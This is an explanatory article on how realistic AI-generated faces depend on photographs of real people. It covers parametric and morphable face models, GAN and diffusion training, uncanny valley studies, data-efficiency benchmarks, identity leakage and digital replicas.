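# Why realistic AI-generated people depend on images of real people

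## What does it mean to generate a human likeness from examples?

Human image synthesis is the making of realistic pictures of people by computer. Most systems that now do this are generators, which are trained models that produce new images. A generator gets its internal settings from training data, which for faces means photographs, video or scans, nearly all of them of real people. The resulting portrait may show somebody no one has ever met, or it may be a likeness, a depiction by which others can recognise a particular person. A convincing face need not be a likeness, but the two are easily confused when people claim that these systems depend on images of real people. Whether that claim is true depends on which images and which people it refers to.

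### Instructions and examples

In traditional computer graphics, a programmer creates a face by writing down its shape and the rules by which it moves. The alternative is to write a procedure that adjusts a model's settings until its pictures resemble a set of examples.

Parke's doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, *A Parametric Model for Human Faces* (1974), shows what drawing by instruction involves. He built a face out of polygons and controlled it with numbers for features such as the arch of the eyebrows, the opening of the eyelids, the rotation of the jaw, and the width of the nose. A set of values specified a face and its expression. He took the basic shape from a plastic model of a head and mirrored one half of the face to make the other.

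Parke had trouble with speech. He mouthed a poem in front of a mirror and turned the lip movements he saw into settings for the model. The result was "quite disappointing", with lips that seemed to move about twice as fast as the words. He smoothed the jaw movement, then tucked the lower lip for "f" and "v", then varied the width of the mouth, but it still looked wrong. He didn't notice that an actor reciting the poem used his upper lip until he went through film of the performance frame by frame. The model had no setting for the upper lip, so Parke added one and took the values from the film, which made the speech much more convincing.

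He had looked at faces all his life and had still left out the upper lip. When a model learns from examples, nobody has to notice such details or put them into words. If upper lips move in the training data, the model can pick up the movement. But nobody can easily read the rules back out afterwards, and the examples have to come from somewhere.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both generated and real images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to be right more often and the generator to make the discriminator wrong. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. *Generative Adversarial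 Networks* (2017), an overview of the technique, stresses that the generator "has no direct access to real images". The generator still depends on those images, because every correction to it comes through the discriminator, which is trained on them, and without them the corrections would have no target.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) mixed real pictures with random amounts of noise and trained a network to predict the noise they had added. To make a new picture, they started from pure noise and used the network to remove a little of it at each of a thousand steps. Since the starting noise contains no hidden picture, each step moves it towards whatever the training data made probable. After training on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model generated faces. The network that makes the pictures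 takes real photographs, with noise added, directly as input during training.

### From painted polygons to learned generators

Real people served as models for computer-generated faces well before any of this learning. In *Computer Generated Animation of Faces* (1972), Parke described an earlier face for which he painted a net of polygons onto an assistant's skin, photographed each expression from the front and the side, and measured the positions of the polygons' corners from the photographs. About 250 polygons and 400 corners were enough for a face. His wife Vicky was one of the models, according to Boing Boing (2020). Researchers later began to use statistics to derive descriptions of faces from many examples. *3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Smith and colleagues, 2019) traces this approach back to "eigenfaces", a method of the late 1980s and early 1990s that worked on the grey levels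 of photographs. When a user changed a setting, features faded in and out instead of moving, so no single setting controlled the distance between the eyes. In *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (1999), Blanz and Vetter instead used three-dimensional laser scans of 100 men and 100 women. They matched the scans point for point, nose tip to nose tip, so that a blend of several heads was also a plausible head.

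GANs followed in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their samples, which included faces, were better than those of existing methods. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN and a new training set of 70,000 portraits, each 1,024 pixels square. Diffusion models then became a dominant choice for high-quality images. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, reports that many top systems have since moved to flow matching and rectified flow, related methods that also start from noise but need fewer steps. Training sets have also grown a great deal. Shirvani reports that one component of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 learned from roughly 650 million captioned images. The large companies have also disclosed less about their image generators, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out whose photographs were used for training.

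### How a real person's image gets in

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a portrait of a smiling woman of about sixty in reading glasses for a leaflet. Its designer can get one in several ways, which differ in what they take from real people.

The designer might ask a generator for such a woman and use whatever comes out. Real people are then involved only through the training data, which was collected in bulk long before anyone thought of the leaflet. The 70,000 portraits used to train StyleGAN came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, under permissive licences. The collectors filtered them automatically, then used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs, to remove the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* also reports that the set covers eyeglasses and hats much better than CelebA-HQ does. That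 coverage strongly affects whether the woman in the leaflet gets believable glasses.

The designer might instead give the finished generator a photograph of a real person, such as the chain's longest-serving pharmacist, and ask for a picture of her in better light. That photograph is a reference image, which steers one output without changing the generator's settings. If the designer trained the generator further on a dozen photographs of her, those would be training data. Blanz and Vetter did an early version of this. They matched their model to a single photograph of a face to obtain a 3D head of that person, then altered the head so that the person gained or lost weight, frowned or smiled. Because they had built the model from scans of other people, it could estimate what one photograph leaves out, such as the depth of the face.

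The designer could instead commission a 3D scan of the pharmacist, a measured record of the shape and skin of her head for use in computer graphics. She would sit in front of a set of cameras, software would reconstruct the surface, and the designer could then show her from any angle. Early laser scanners required people to sit still for several seconds, as Egger and colleagues recount, but camera rigs can now record a face in a single shot. Each scan records one person, but a few hundred can be used as training data for a statistical model of heads in general. Egger and colleagues call a representative set of 3D shapes the key ingredient of such a model, and the typical way to get one is to measure real people. They also point to models that learn 3D shape directly from ordinary photographs, which don't require a scanner but still need images of real people.

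These routes combine. A reference image must be used with a generator, which has its own training data, so the improved portrait of the pharmacist draws on both her photograph and photographs of many strangers.

### Whose face comes out

The woman in the leaflet may not match any real person. No one can check a face against everyone alive, so this can only mean that no match has been found. If she appears as a character in an advertisement or a film, she is a synthetic performer, a computer-made character that looks human but depicts no identifiable person. StyleGAN gives some idea of where such a face comes from. Users can reduce how far each generated face departs from the average, and at zero every face becomes the same "mean" face of the training set. This face is similar across trained networks. Probably none of the people in the Flickr training portraits had that face, though all the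 portraits contributed to it.

The generated woman on the leaflet may also resemble a real person without anyone intending it. A retired teacher might pick up the leaflet and have her children ask when she posed for it. The resemblance could be chance, because a plausible face is bound to look like some of the billions of people alive, whether or not they have ever been photographed. But perhaps the teacher's photograph was in the training data and the generator produced a face too close to it. Researchers investigate this with face embeddings, lists of numbers that software computes from face images so that images of the same person get similar numbers. They call it identity leakage when generated faces resemble people in the source data more closely than different real people resemble one another. The concern dates back to the first GAN paper, in which Goodfellow and colleagues printed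 some of their samples beside the nearest training image to show that the model had not memorised it. They checked a small selection by eye.

The portrait of the pharmacist is different because the designer meant it to be her. It is a digital replica, a realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable real person, whether or not she agreed to it. Her agreement matters for other reasons, including the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, image or voice. A replica of someone famous may not require a reference image. If the training data held enough captioned photographs of an actress, her name in the request can be sufficient.

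To tell which of these it is, one has to know how the designer made the picture and who recognises it. The same picture could look like a stranger to everyone in the designer's office and like the teacher to everyone in her street.

### The argument for dependence

The reasoning behind the claim that realistic generated people depend on real ones goes roughly like this:

1. Viewers notice small errors in faces.
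2. The regularities of real faces are too many to write down by hand.
3. So a system that is to satisfy viewers must take those regularities from real people.

Parke stated the opening premise in 1972: "We notice small deviations from our concept of how a face should appear." He treated it as common knowledge and did not measure it. Psychologists have since studied something close to it as the uncanny valley, the drop in liking and rise in eeriness reported for figures that look almost but not fully human. How accurate a likeness must be depends on the picture. A small still portrait on a leaflet gives viewers fewer chances to notice a mistake than a talking head does, and Parke's early attempts failed when the face had to talk.

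The missing upper lip is decent evidence for the premise about regularities. So is his admission, at the end of the dissertation, that it was not clear which settings a model should have for the shape of a face. He thought nostril size, lip thickness and the shape of the teeth might be worth trying. But one programmer's difficulties in 1974 show only that the job is long, not that it is impossible, and graphics studios have had half a century to get further. The premise is best read as a practical claim about what anybody could write down in a reasonable time.

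The argument also doesn't establish that regularities taken from real people must come from *images* of them. An anatomist's measurements and a sculptor's sense of proportion come from real people too. Parke's plastic head was not a photograph of anyone, although its sculptor had presumably looked at many heads. The conclusion needs a further premise, that only images are a practical source of enough detail. That may well be true, but it depends on expense and technique, and it could change.

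Even if we accept that generated people need images of real people, this can mean either that a generator needs images of some people or that it needs the image of a particular person. The argument supports only the first claim. Similarly, an opinion poll needs respondents, but it doesn't need any particular respondent. If any one portrait were removed from the 70,000, the remaining 69,999 would almost certainly train a generator that no viewer could tell from the original.

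Developers could leave out any one portrait, but not all of them. The need for a collection of portraits therefore doesn't show that any particular person's picture was necessary, and being able to leave out one person's picture doesn't show that developers could do without everyone's.

The claim that an image depends on a particular person is much stronger for a digital replica. However large the training set, a portrait of the pharmacist needs something that shows what she in particular looks like, such as a photograph or a scan, or failing those, a good drawing or a close double. Some cases fall in between. If a training set held only three women over sixty in reading glasses, the woman in the leaflet would probably depend a good deal on those three.

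## Why do almost realistic faces disturb people?

Most of the psychologists who have tested Parke's premise about small errors in faces started from an essay about robots. Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, wrote it in 1970 for the magazine *Energy*. *The Uncanny Valley* (2012) is the first English translation he authorised.

### Mori's curve

Mori drew a graph of how much affinity people feel for a thing against how human it looks. An industrial robot is near the origin because it hardly resembles a person and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first peak. After that peak, the curve drops below zero, and near the bottom Mori put a realistic prosthetic hand, which looks real until someone shakes it and feels its cold, limp grip. The curve then rises to a second, higher peak, where he put a healthy person.

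Mori expected movement to make the peaks higher and the valley deeper. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face for smiling, and its smile turned creepy when it ran at half speed. Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak rather than the second. He guessed that the unease comes from an instinct for self-preservation that keeps people away from corpses and other nearby dangers.

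Mori's curve plots no measurements. *The Uncanny Valley Hypothesis and beyond* (Cheetham, 2017) points out that he never tested the idea, and in 1970 there were no robots that looked like people to test it on. When Kageki interviewed him four decades later for *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), he called the valley his intuition, and advice to robot designers more than a scientific statement. He traced it to a childhood dislike of wax figures. Yet the hypothesis has acquired an almost "natural-law"-like status, according to *No Place for Robots*, a critique of the essay.

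### What is wrong with an almost human face

A face can become more human in its skin, eyes, proportions or movement, but Mori's graph puts all of these on one axis. Later researchers have tried to work out which faults disturb people.

One explanation is that people dislike a mismatch in realism between parts of a face, such as human skin around a doll's eyes. Another is atypicality, meaning an unusual feature, such as very large eyes, on a face that otherwise looks human. A third is category ambiguity, where the viewer can't tell whether the thing is a person. These explanations overlap, but some cases distinguish them. Photographic eyes on a cartoon face should look eerie if mismatch is the cause, whereas atypicality predicts eeriness only in humanlike faces. In a series of images that blends a mannequin's face into a woman's, changing every feature to the same degree, the halfway face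 contains no mismatch but should still be the most disturbing if ambiguity is the cause.

Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, narrowed 550 search results to 17 usable studies and counted how many supported each explanation. All four tests of mismatched realism supported it. In one, people saw a robot or a human speaking with a synthetic or a human voice, and found the mismatched pairs eerier. Three of the four tests of atypical features supported that explanation too. The exception used a rolled-back eye, which may look unpleasant on any face, realistic or not.

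Neither of the two tests of the ambiguity explanation supported it. Viewers sort a series of blended faces quite sharply into artificial and human, but they didn't particularly dislike the faces at the border. The reviewers, Kätsyri and colleagues, had excluded two studies whose results favored the explanation. In one, the blending had probably left visible flaws in the middle pictures, and two participants volunteered that they had judged the faces by that noise. The exclusion seems fair, but it leaves very little evidence for or against the explanation, and the reviewers called the results too scarce for firm conclusions.

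A larger experiment two years later did find an effect of ambiguity. Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, showed 72 people 60 photographs for up to twelve seconds each and let them press a key to dismiss any picture. The photographs showed mechanical robots, robots with a humanlike head on a machine's body, robots easily mistaken for people, ordinary people, people with bionic limbs, and people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole visible eye. Viewers rated both the atypical and the ambiguous figures as eerier than the ordinary robots and people. They dismissed ordinary figures mostly out of boredom, but were much more likely to say they dismissed atypical or ambiguous ones because they were unnerved.

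Among the robots, viewers found those with a mismatched head and body eeriest, rating them 6.1 on average, compared with 3.6 for robots that could pass as human and 2.5 for plainly mechanical ones. Among the humans, they found people wearing black lenses eeriest, at 6.1, compared with 4.5 for people with bionic limbs. Strait and colleagues intended the lenses to make it unclear whether the wearer was human. But viewers also rated these people as by far the most atypical humans in the set, and television often uses such eyes to mark a character as not human. Viewers also found the humanlike robots more atypical than the mechanical ones. So people find hard-to-classify figures eerie, but the experiment can't show that the difficulty of classifying them is the reason.

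### Tolerance falls as realism rises

People who make realistic faces need to know how much error viewers will accept more than they need to know which explanation is correct. MacDorman and colleagues studied this in 2009 with computer-made faces of varying realism. According to Kätsyri and colleagues, enlarged eyes looked worst on the most realistic face, and extreme proportions were eeriest on faces close to human. People also agreed more closely about which proportions looked best when the skin texture was more realistic.

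Diel and Lewis (2022), in *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, cite an earlier experiment by Green and colleagues that complicates this a little. People did not accept a narrower range of proportions in more humanlike faces, but they reacted more strongly to departures from the best proportions. "Tolerance" here therefore mainly means how harshly viewers judge an error of a given size.

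Diel and Lewis then tested whether knowing a face has the same effect as realism. They chose five celebrities who were well known in Britain but hardly known in Germany, such as Gary Lineker, and five for whom the reverse was true, such as Thomas Gottschalk. With 33 British and 33 German participants, every face was familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other, so differences between the faces could not explain the result. They moved the eyes apart and the mouth down in four steps, and showed each version upright and upside down. Participants rated how eerie, creepy, strange and repulsive each one looked.

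People found every face more uncanny as it became more distorted, but uncanniness rose faster for familiar faces and for upright ones. Without distortion, unfamiliar faces seemed slightly more uncanny than familiar ones, but at the greatest distortion familiar faces seemed more uncanny. Similarly, undistorted faces seemed more uncanny upside down, but badly distorted faces seemed more uncanny upright.

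In a second task, participants judged whether two versions of a face were identical. They were better at spotting large changes when the faces were upright, and familiarity helped too. How often people missed the difference accounted for about 37% of the variation in uncanniness. This fits the idea that people are more disturbed because they see the distortion more clearly, although the two measures would be somewhat correlated anyway, since larger distortions are both easier to see and eerier.

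A follow-up with 42 people varied realism directly. It used the same photographs, two stylised versions of each, and cartoon characters, including Homer Simpson, Shrek, and Soviet and Russian characters that British viewers were unlikely to know. Even the smaller distortion made familiar people seem more uncanny in upright photographs. When those photographs were made to resemble drawings, only the larger distortion had this effect. Neither distortion had a reliable effect on unfamiliar cartoon characters shown upside down.

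Diel and Lewis found that a valley like Mori's accounted for 53% of the variation in these ratings, while a set of straight lines, steeper for more realistic faces, accounted for 55%. If the lines describe the ratings better, every face loses appeal as it departs from what viewers expect, realistic faces lose it faster, and there is no special near-human zone. The comparison was exploratory and the margin is small, but the straight-line account explains why people accept Homer Simpson's eyes and would not accept them on a newsreader.

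### Where the viewer's standard comes from

If the unease came from an instinct about corpses or disease, only things that look alive should cause it. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, tried to produce it with greebles, computer-made figures with a body and four protruding parts. Psychologists use greebles because nobody has grown up seeing them. Diel and Lewis trained 21 students for about an hour a day over five days to tell individual greebles apart by name, and compared them with 24 students who had never seen one. Everyone then rated normal greebles and distorted ones, in which three of the four parts had been moved.

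The untrained students found the distorted greebles no more uncanny than the normal ones, but the trained students found them much more uncanny, by 1.2 standard deviations. Five hours of practice had given them a sense of how a greeble ought to look and a dislike of greebles that broke the pattern. But Diel and Lewis tried only one kind of distortion, and greebles look enough like animals that an instinct about living things may play some part. The students who had learned the names best also did not find the distorted greebles any more uncanny than their classmates did. Still, it is hard to see how an inborn alarm alone could distinguish a correct greeble from an incorrect one.

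By the same reasoning, people judge a generated face by what they have learned from the many real people they have seen. Some evidence for this comes from a memory test in *Those Virtual People all Look the Same to me* (Kätsyri, 2018), in which 64 people learned a set of faces and later tried to pick them out. They mistook new faces for learned ones more often when the faces were computer-rendered than when they were real. Skill with real faces apparently doesn't carry over fully to rendered ones.

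Familiarity also makes a digital replica harder to get right than a face that belongs to nobody. If a portrait of the pharmacist from the leaflet showed her eyes slightly too far apart, her colleagues would probably object, while a customer who had never met her might see nothing wrong. Such an error can bother people who know her because the face looks less like her, even if it looks just as human.

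### A model based on surprise

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, put mismatch and ambiguity into a single mathematical model. Their imagined viewer has one expectation of how human a typical robot looks and another for a typical person. The worse an expectation fits what the viewer sees, the greater the surprise. Affinity is surprise with the sign reversed, averaged over the two categories according to how probable each one seems:

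A(y) = p(robot | y) × ln p(y | robot) + p(human | y) × ln p(y | human)

Here *y* is how human the figure looks. In the main example, the typical robot is at 0 and the typical person is at 10. Affinity is about −2.2 for the typical robot and −1.5 for the typical person, but it drops to −3.8 around 6, where neither expectation fits well. A longer version of the formula accounts for movement by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between how human a figure looks and how human its movements are.

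The example also represents falling tolerance in a simple way. Honda and colleagues make the expectation for people narrower than the one for robots, so a departure from the typical person adds four times as much surprise as an equal departure from the typical robot. They assumed this difference rather than discovering it, but it agrees with what Diel and Lewis measured.

The model predicts that blurring a picture should make the valley shallower, because a viewer who sees less clearly has less reason to be surprised. Blurring had this effect in a test with 33 adults, who rated blends of robot and human faces for familiarity. But blending tends to leave flaws in the middle of the series, as Kätsyri and colleagues warn, and blurring would hide those too. The model also predicted that blurring the robot picture viewers saw beforehand would loosen their expectations and raise their ratings of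 the in-between faces, but this prediction failed.

### When the effect does not appear

Tests have mostly failed to support the simple form of Mori's curve, in which anything almost human repels people. Kätsyri and colleagues found this pattern in only one of eight studies, and that study used pictures of hands. In seven of nine studies, people liked things more as they became more human. More recent work gives the curve more support. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (2025), which pools results from many experiments, reports that people found avatars of medium realism eerier than those of low or high realism. The medium ones had odd eye details, overly smooth skin and rigid expressions, so those faults may explain the result better than being halfway to human does.

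Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Mori's word for what people feel, *shinwakan*, has no direct English equivalent, and translators have rendered it as familiarity, likability and affinity. These are not the same, since a face may be familiar but unpleasant. Kätsyri and colleagues found no term used in more than half of the studies they reviewed. The choice of measure can determine the result. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), ratings dipped for androids, between robots and people, on emotional scales such as liking, friendliness and anxiety, though on most of the ten scales viewers placed the androids closer to the robots than to real people.

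The effect also varies between viewers. Waters (2025), in *Uncanny or Not?*, analysed 57 comments from a Reddit forum for autistic people. About a quarter described the usual unease, 14% reported none, and some found real faces uncanny. Waters concludes that three quarters respond atypically, but that figure includes many comments that fitted none of the study's main categories, and the study had no comparison group. An experiment by Feng and colleagues, which Waters summarises, is better evidence. It compared 26 autistic children with 26 typically developing children, aged five to eight, on faces with varying realism and eye size. Only the typically developing children showed the effect.

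These objections weaken the idea of a universal uncanny valley much more than they weaken the finding that many viewers react badly to visible faults in a face, especially a realistic one. People who make realistic faces need only the second claim to be true.

### Many things right at once

If mismatched features disturb people, improving one part of a face can make the whole look worse. Photographic skin on a plastic-looking character, for example, makes its plastic eyes more conspicuous. A face with correct shapes can also look wrong when it moves. *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions* (2023) reports that badly timed facial movements look uncanny even on real people.

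Suppose a realistic face requires twenty independent details to be right, such as the spacing of the eyes, the wetness of the lips and the way light passes through the ears. A method that gets each detail right 95% of the time would get all twenty right in only about 36% of faces. Real features depend on one another, which makes it harder to write rules for them. The right shadow under a nose, for example, depends on the nose, the skin and the lamp. Parke could improve his talking face by adding an upper lip because the face was so far from realistic that viewers forgave its other flaws. If it had looked like a photograph, he would also have had to correct the skin, the eyes and the timing of the jaw, and make them consistent with one another.

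## How does a generator learn a convincing face from photographs?

To get many details right at once, a generator has to learn the distribution of faces, meaning how common each possible face is and therefore which features tend to occur together.

### Features that vary together

In an invented example, nose width and mouth width have a correlation of 0.8, so people with wide noses mostly have wide mouths too. Each width is measured on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above it. If the widths follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 has a value of +2 or more for each feature, and just as many have −2 or less.

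Now compare a face at (+2, +2) with a face at (+2, −2). Judged one feature at a time, they are equally ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a combination lies from the average, given how the features vary together. For two standardised features *a* and *b* with correlation *r*, it is:

d = √[(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)]

The face with the wide nose and wide mouth lies 2.1 units from the average, and the face with the wide nose and narrow mouth lies 6.3 units away. If the two features jointly follow a bell curve, the first face is about 50 million times as common as the second. A face with the wide nose and an exactly average mouth lies 3.3 units from the average, which is further than the first face, even though only one of its features is unusual.

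A generator that had learned each feature separately would produce both faces equally often. Someone who has met thousands of people would probably find the mismatched one odd, perhaps without being able to say which feature was wrong.

Real pictures contain far more than two features. A colour picture 256 pixels square consists of 196,608 numbers, which form about 19 billion pairs, and many regularities involve more than two numbers. Some of these regularities connect distant parts of the picture. Farid, in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, lists mismatched earrings and glasses frames among the signs of a StyleGAN face. Each earring may look fine by itself, but the generator hasn't fully learned that the two usually match.

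### One training step of a GAN

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest between generator and discriminator as a single formula:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here *x* is a photograph drawn at random from the training data, and *z* is a list of random numbers. *G* is the generator, and G(z) is the image it makes from that list. *D* is the discriminator, which scores any image from 0 (certainly generated) to 1 (certainly real). *E* means the average over many random draws, *log* is the natural logarithm, and *V* is the resulting value. Training adjusts the discriminator to make V larger ("max_D") and the generator to make V smaller ("min_G").

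Real photographs enter only as *x*, in the term log D(x), and the generator does not appear in that term. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of photographs and an equally large batch of random lists, and run the lists through the generator.
2. Score all the images with the discriminator. If a photograph gets 0.9 and a generated face gets 0.2, the pair contributes log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33.
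3. Adjust the discriminator's settings slightly in the direction that raises V.
4. Draw new random lists, make new images and adjust the generator's settings in the direction that lowers V. This uses no photographs.

Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty. At that point log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, so it produces only small corrections to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives stronger corrections. They also prove that, with sufficiently flexible networks, the generator does best when its images have exactly the same distribution as the data. The discriminator's best option is then to score every image 0.5, and V is −1.39.

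For a given generator, the best possible discriminator scores an image p / (p + q), where *p* is how common the image is among photographs and *q* is how common it is among generated images. In the nose and mouth example, if the generator draws the two features independently, this discriminator gives the (+2, +2) face 0.91 and the (+2, −2) face about 0.0000002. The generator gets a strong correction for the second combination, even though neither feature is wrong by itself.

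### One training step of a diffusion model

A diffusion model needs no opponent. Ho and colleagues trained theirs to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, t)‖² ]

The photograph, *x₀*, appears inside the brackets as part of the network's input. *ε* is random noise of the same size as the photograph. The mixture of photograph and noise gets noisier as the step number *t* rises from 1 to 1,000, because *ᾱₜ*, a number between 0 and 1, falls. *ε_θ* is the network's estimate of the noise, and *θ* is the network's settings. The double bars and the square mean the sum of the squared errors over the whole photograph, and *E* is the average over random choices of photograph, noise and step number.

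One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a photograph, a step number and fresh noise.
2. Mix them. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the photograph has a weight of 0.95 at step 100 and the noise 0.32. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1,000 almost nothing of the photograph remains.
3. Give the network the mixture and the step number, and let it estimate the noise.
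4. Compare the estimate with the noise that went in, and adjust θ to reduce the squared error.

To separate the noise from the face, the network has to estimate the hidden features from the visible ones. Suppose the noise leaves the nose readable at +2 but hides the mouth. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the best estimate for the mouth is +1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a mouth at −2 would be six standard deviations away. Always predicting an average mouth would produce larger errors, so training would move the network's settings away from that prediction.

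Flow matching, a newer method related to diffusion, changes what the network predicts. *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version, which draws a straight line from noise *z₀* to *z₁*, a compressed code of a real photograph. The network learns to predict the line's direction, *z₁ − z₀*, from points along it, so its training target still depends directly on the photograph.

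### As the photographs become fewer

Researchers usually score a generator by its Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They run real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and compare the features it computes:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here *m* and *m′* are the average features of the real and the generated images. *C* and *C′* are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. *Tr* is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better, and zero means the averages and covariances agree. In the invented nose and mouth example, a generator with the right averages and spreads but no correlation scores 0.42.

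Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, studied why a GAN fails when photographs are scarce. They trained StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, on random subsets of FFHQ, the set of 70,000 Flickr portraits. Training started the same way each time, but FID eventually stopped falling and began to rise, sooner when there were fewer photographs. The discriminator was memorising its training photographs and scored real portraits from outside the training set more and more like generated ones. Its corrections came to depend on a few features, so the generator could produce nonsense in everything else.

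Their remedy was adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), which randomly flips, turns, shifts or recolours both real and generated images before the discriminator scores them. It does so more often when memorising increases. These changes can leak into the generator's output. For example, if ADA turned every picture by a random number of quarter-turns, the generator could not learn which way up a face goes. Karras and colleagues found leaks unlikely as long as ADA skipped each change more than a fifth of the time.

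The scores below for 1,000 and 5,000 photographs come from *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022), and the rest come from *Data-Efficient Instance Generation from Instance Discrimination* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2021). Yang and colleagues added mirrored copies of the photographs for their ADA scores and for the full set, which helps slightly.

| Photographs from FFHQ | FID, StyleGAN2 | FID, StyleGAN2 with ADA |
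|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 2,000 | 78.80 | 15.60 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 10,000 | 30.73 | 7.29 |
| 70,000 | 3.66 | 3.88 |

With ADA, 1,000 photographs gave a better score than 10,000 without it. More photographs still improved the score at every dataset size. With the full set, ADA made the score slightly worse. Karras and colleagues warn that augmentation "is not a substitute for real data". Judging the generated images by eye, they found quality and variety generally poor with fewer than 30,000 photographs and no augmentation, but still reasonable with 5,000 photographs and ADA.

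FID is less informative for the smallest training sets. Karras and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical generator that only returns its training photographs, and ADA matched that score with 1,000 photographs. Those copies would be flawless faces, so ADA's score of about 21 may reflect missing variety more than flaws in the faces.

Newer work uses even smaller sets, mostly with diffusion and flow matching. The perfect solution to the training objective is to reproduce only the training photographs, and a flexible network can come close to it when photographs are few. Li and colleagues describe the photographs as attractors because the generator ends up near one of them whatever noise it starts from. Their method, LIRF, pauses training to generate candidate faces. It pulls each candidate towards its nearest neighbours in the training set, then expands the set with the candidates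 that needed little correction.

The paper compares LIRF with ADA, the GAN method FakeCLR, and two diffusion methods, EDM and LD-Diffusion. Besides FID, it reports recall, which is roughly the share of all FFHQ portraits that fall within the range of the generated faces.

| Method | FID, 100 photographs | FID, 1,000 | FID, 2,000 | Recall, 100 | Recall, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with ADA (2020) | 85.80 | 21.29 | 15.39 | 0.007 | 0.308 |
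| FakeCLR (2022) | 42.56 | 15.92 | 9.90 | 0.007 | 0.300 |
| EDM (2022) | 79.10 | 44.19 | 31.28 | 0.005 | 0.287 |
| LD-Diffusion (2025) | 28.51 | 17.76 | 14.36 | 0.018 | 0.323 |
| LIRF (2025) | 34.98 | 20.16 | 15.97 | 0.021 | 0.326 |

The newest methods help most when trained on 100 photographs, but even LIRF covers only about 2% of the variety in FFHQ at that size. With 1,000 or 2,000 photographs, FakeCLR still has the best FID.

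Li and colleagues also report precision, the share of generated faces that fall within the range of real ones. LIRF's precision was higher with 100 photographs (0.85) than with 2,000 (0.73), presumably because its faces stayed close to the few photographs it had. StyleGAN2 without augmentation scored only 0.41 with 100 photographs. So a shortage of photographs can produce malformed faces, or decent ones with very little variety.

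Ordinary diffusion training seems to work poorly with only two or three thousand faces. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports only "modest sample quality" from a deliberately small set of 2,048 celebrity portraits. Pairing each photograph with a single noise pattern gave blurry faces and an FID of about 100, while using 8 or 32 patterns per photograph gave sharper faces. *Enhancing Diffusion Face Generation with Contrastive Embeddings and SegFormer Guidance* (2025) reports an FID of 89.90 for a large diffusion model trained on 2,700 portraits. These experiments used different faces and picture sizes, so their scores can't be compared directly with those for FFHQ.

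Earlier training lets some generators produce a particular kind of face from only a handful of extra pictures. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) describes adapting StyleGAN2 to generate babies, or people in sunglasses, with as few as ten examples. The generator had already learned from all of FFHQ, which includes babies and people in sunglasses.

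The earlier pictures don't have to show people. Karras and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs of dogs was as good a starting point for FFHQ as one trained on celebrity portraits. The variety of the earlier pictures seemed to matter more than their subject. A network can probably learn much of what goes into a picture of a face, such as shading and fine texture, from photographs of dogs, but it still needed human portraits to learn to generate people.

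### When the training data contain no faces

Under the objectives above, a generator trained without photographs of real people should produce no faces, not even uncanny ones, because the best generator matches its training data and that data would contain no faces.

OpenAI came close to testing this with an early text-to-image model. According to *GLIDE* (2021), the researchers gathered several hundred million images from the internet, filtered out those containing people, and trained a small model on the rest. They then used adversarial prompts to try to make it generate people, and found no case of it producing a recognisable human.

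The evidence is imperfect because the filtered model had less than a tenth as many parameters as the full GLIDE, so it would have been worse at faces even without the filter. The filter may also have missed some people, and the testers could try only a limited number of prompts.

A further test supports the prediction, though. The researchers paired the filtered model with CLIP, a network trained on unfiltered images to score how well a picture fits a text. The pair produced some recognisable facial expressions. Pairing CLIP with another public generator gave about the same quality, so the knowledge of faces probably came from CLIP, and hence from pictures of people.

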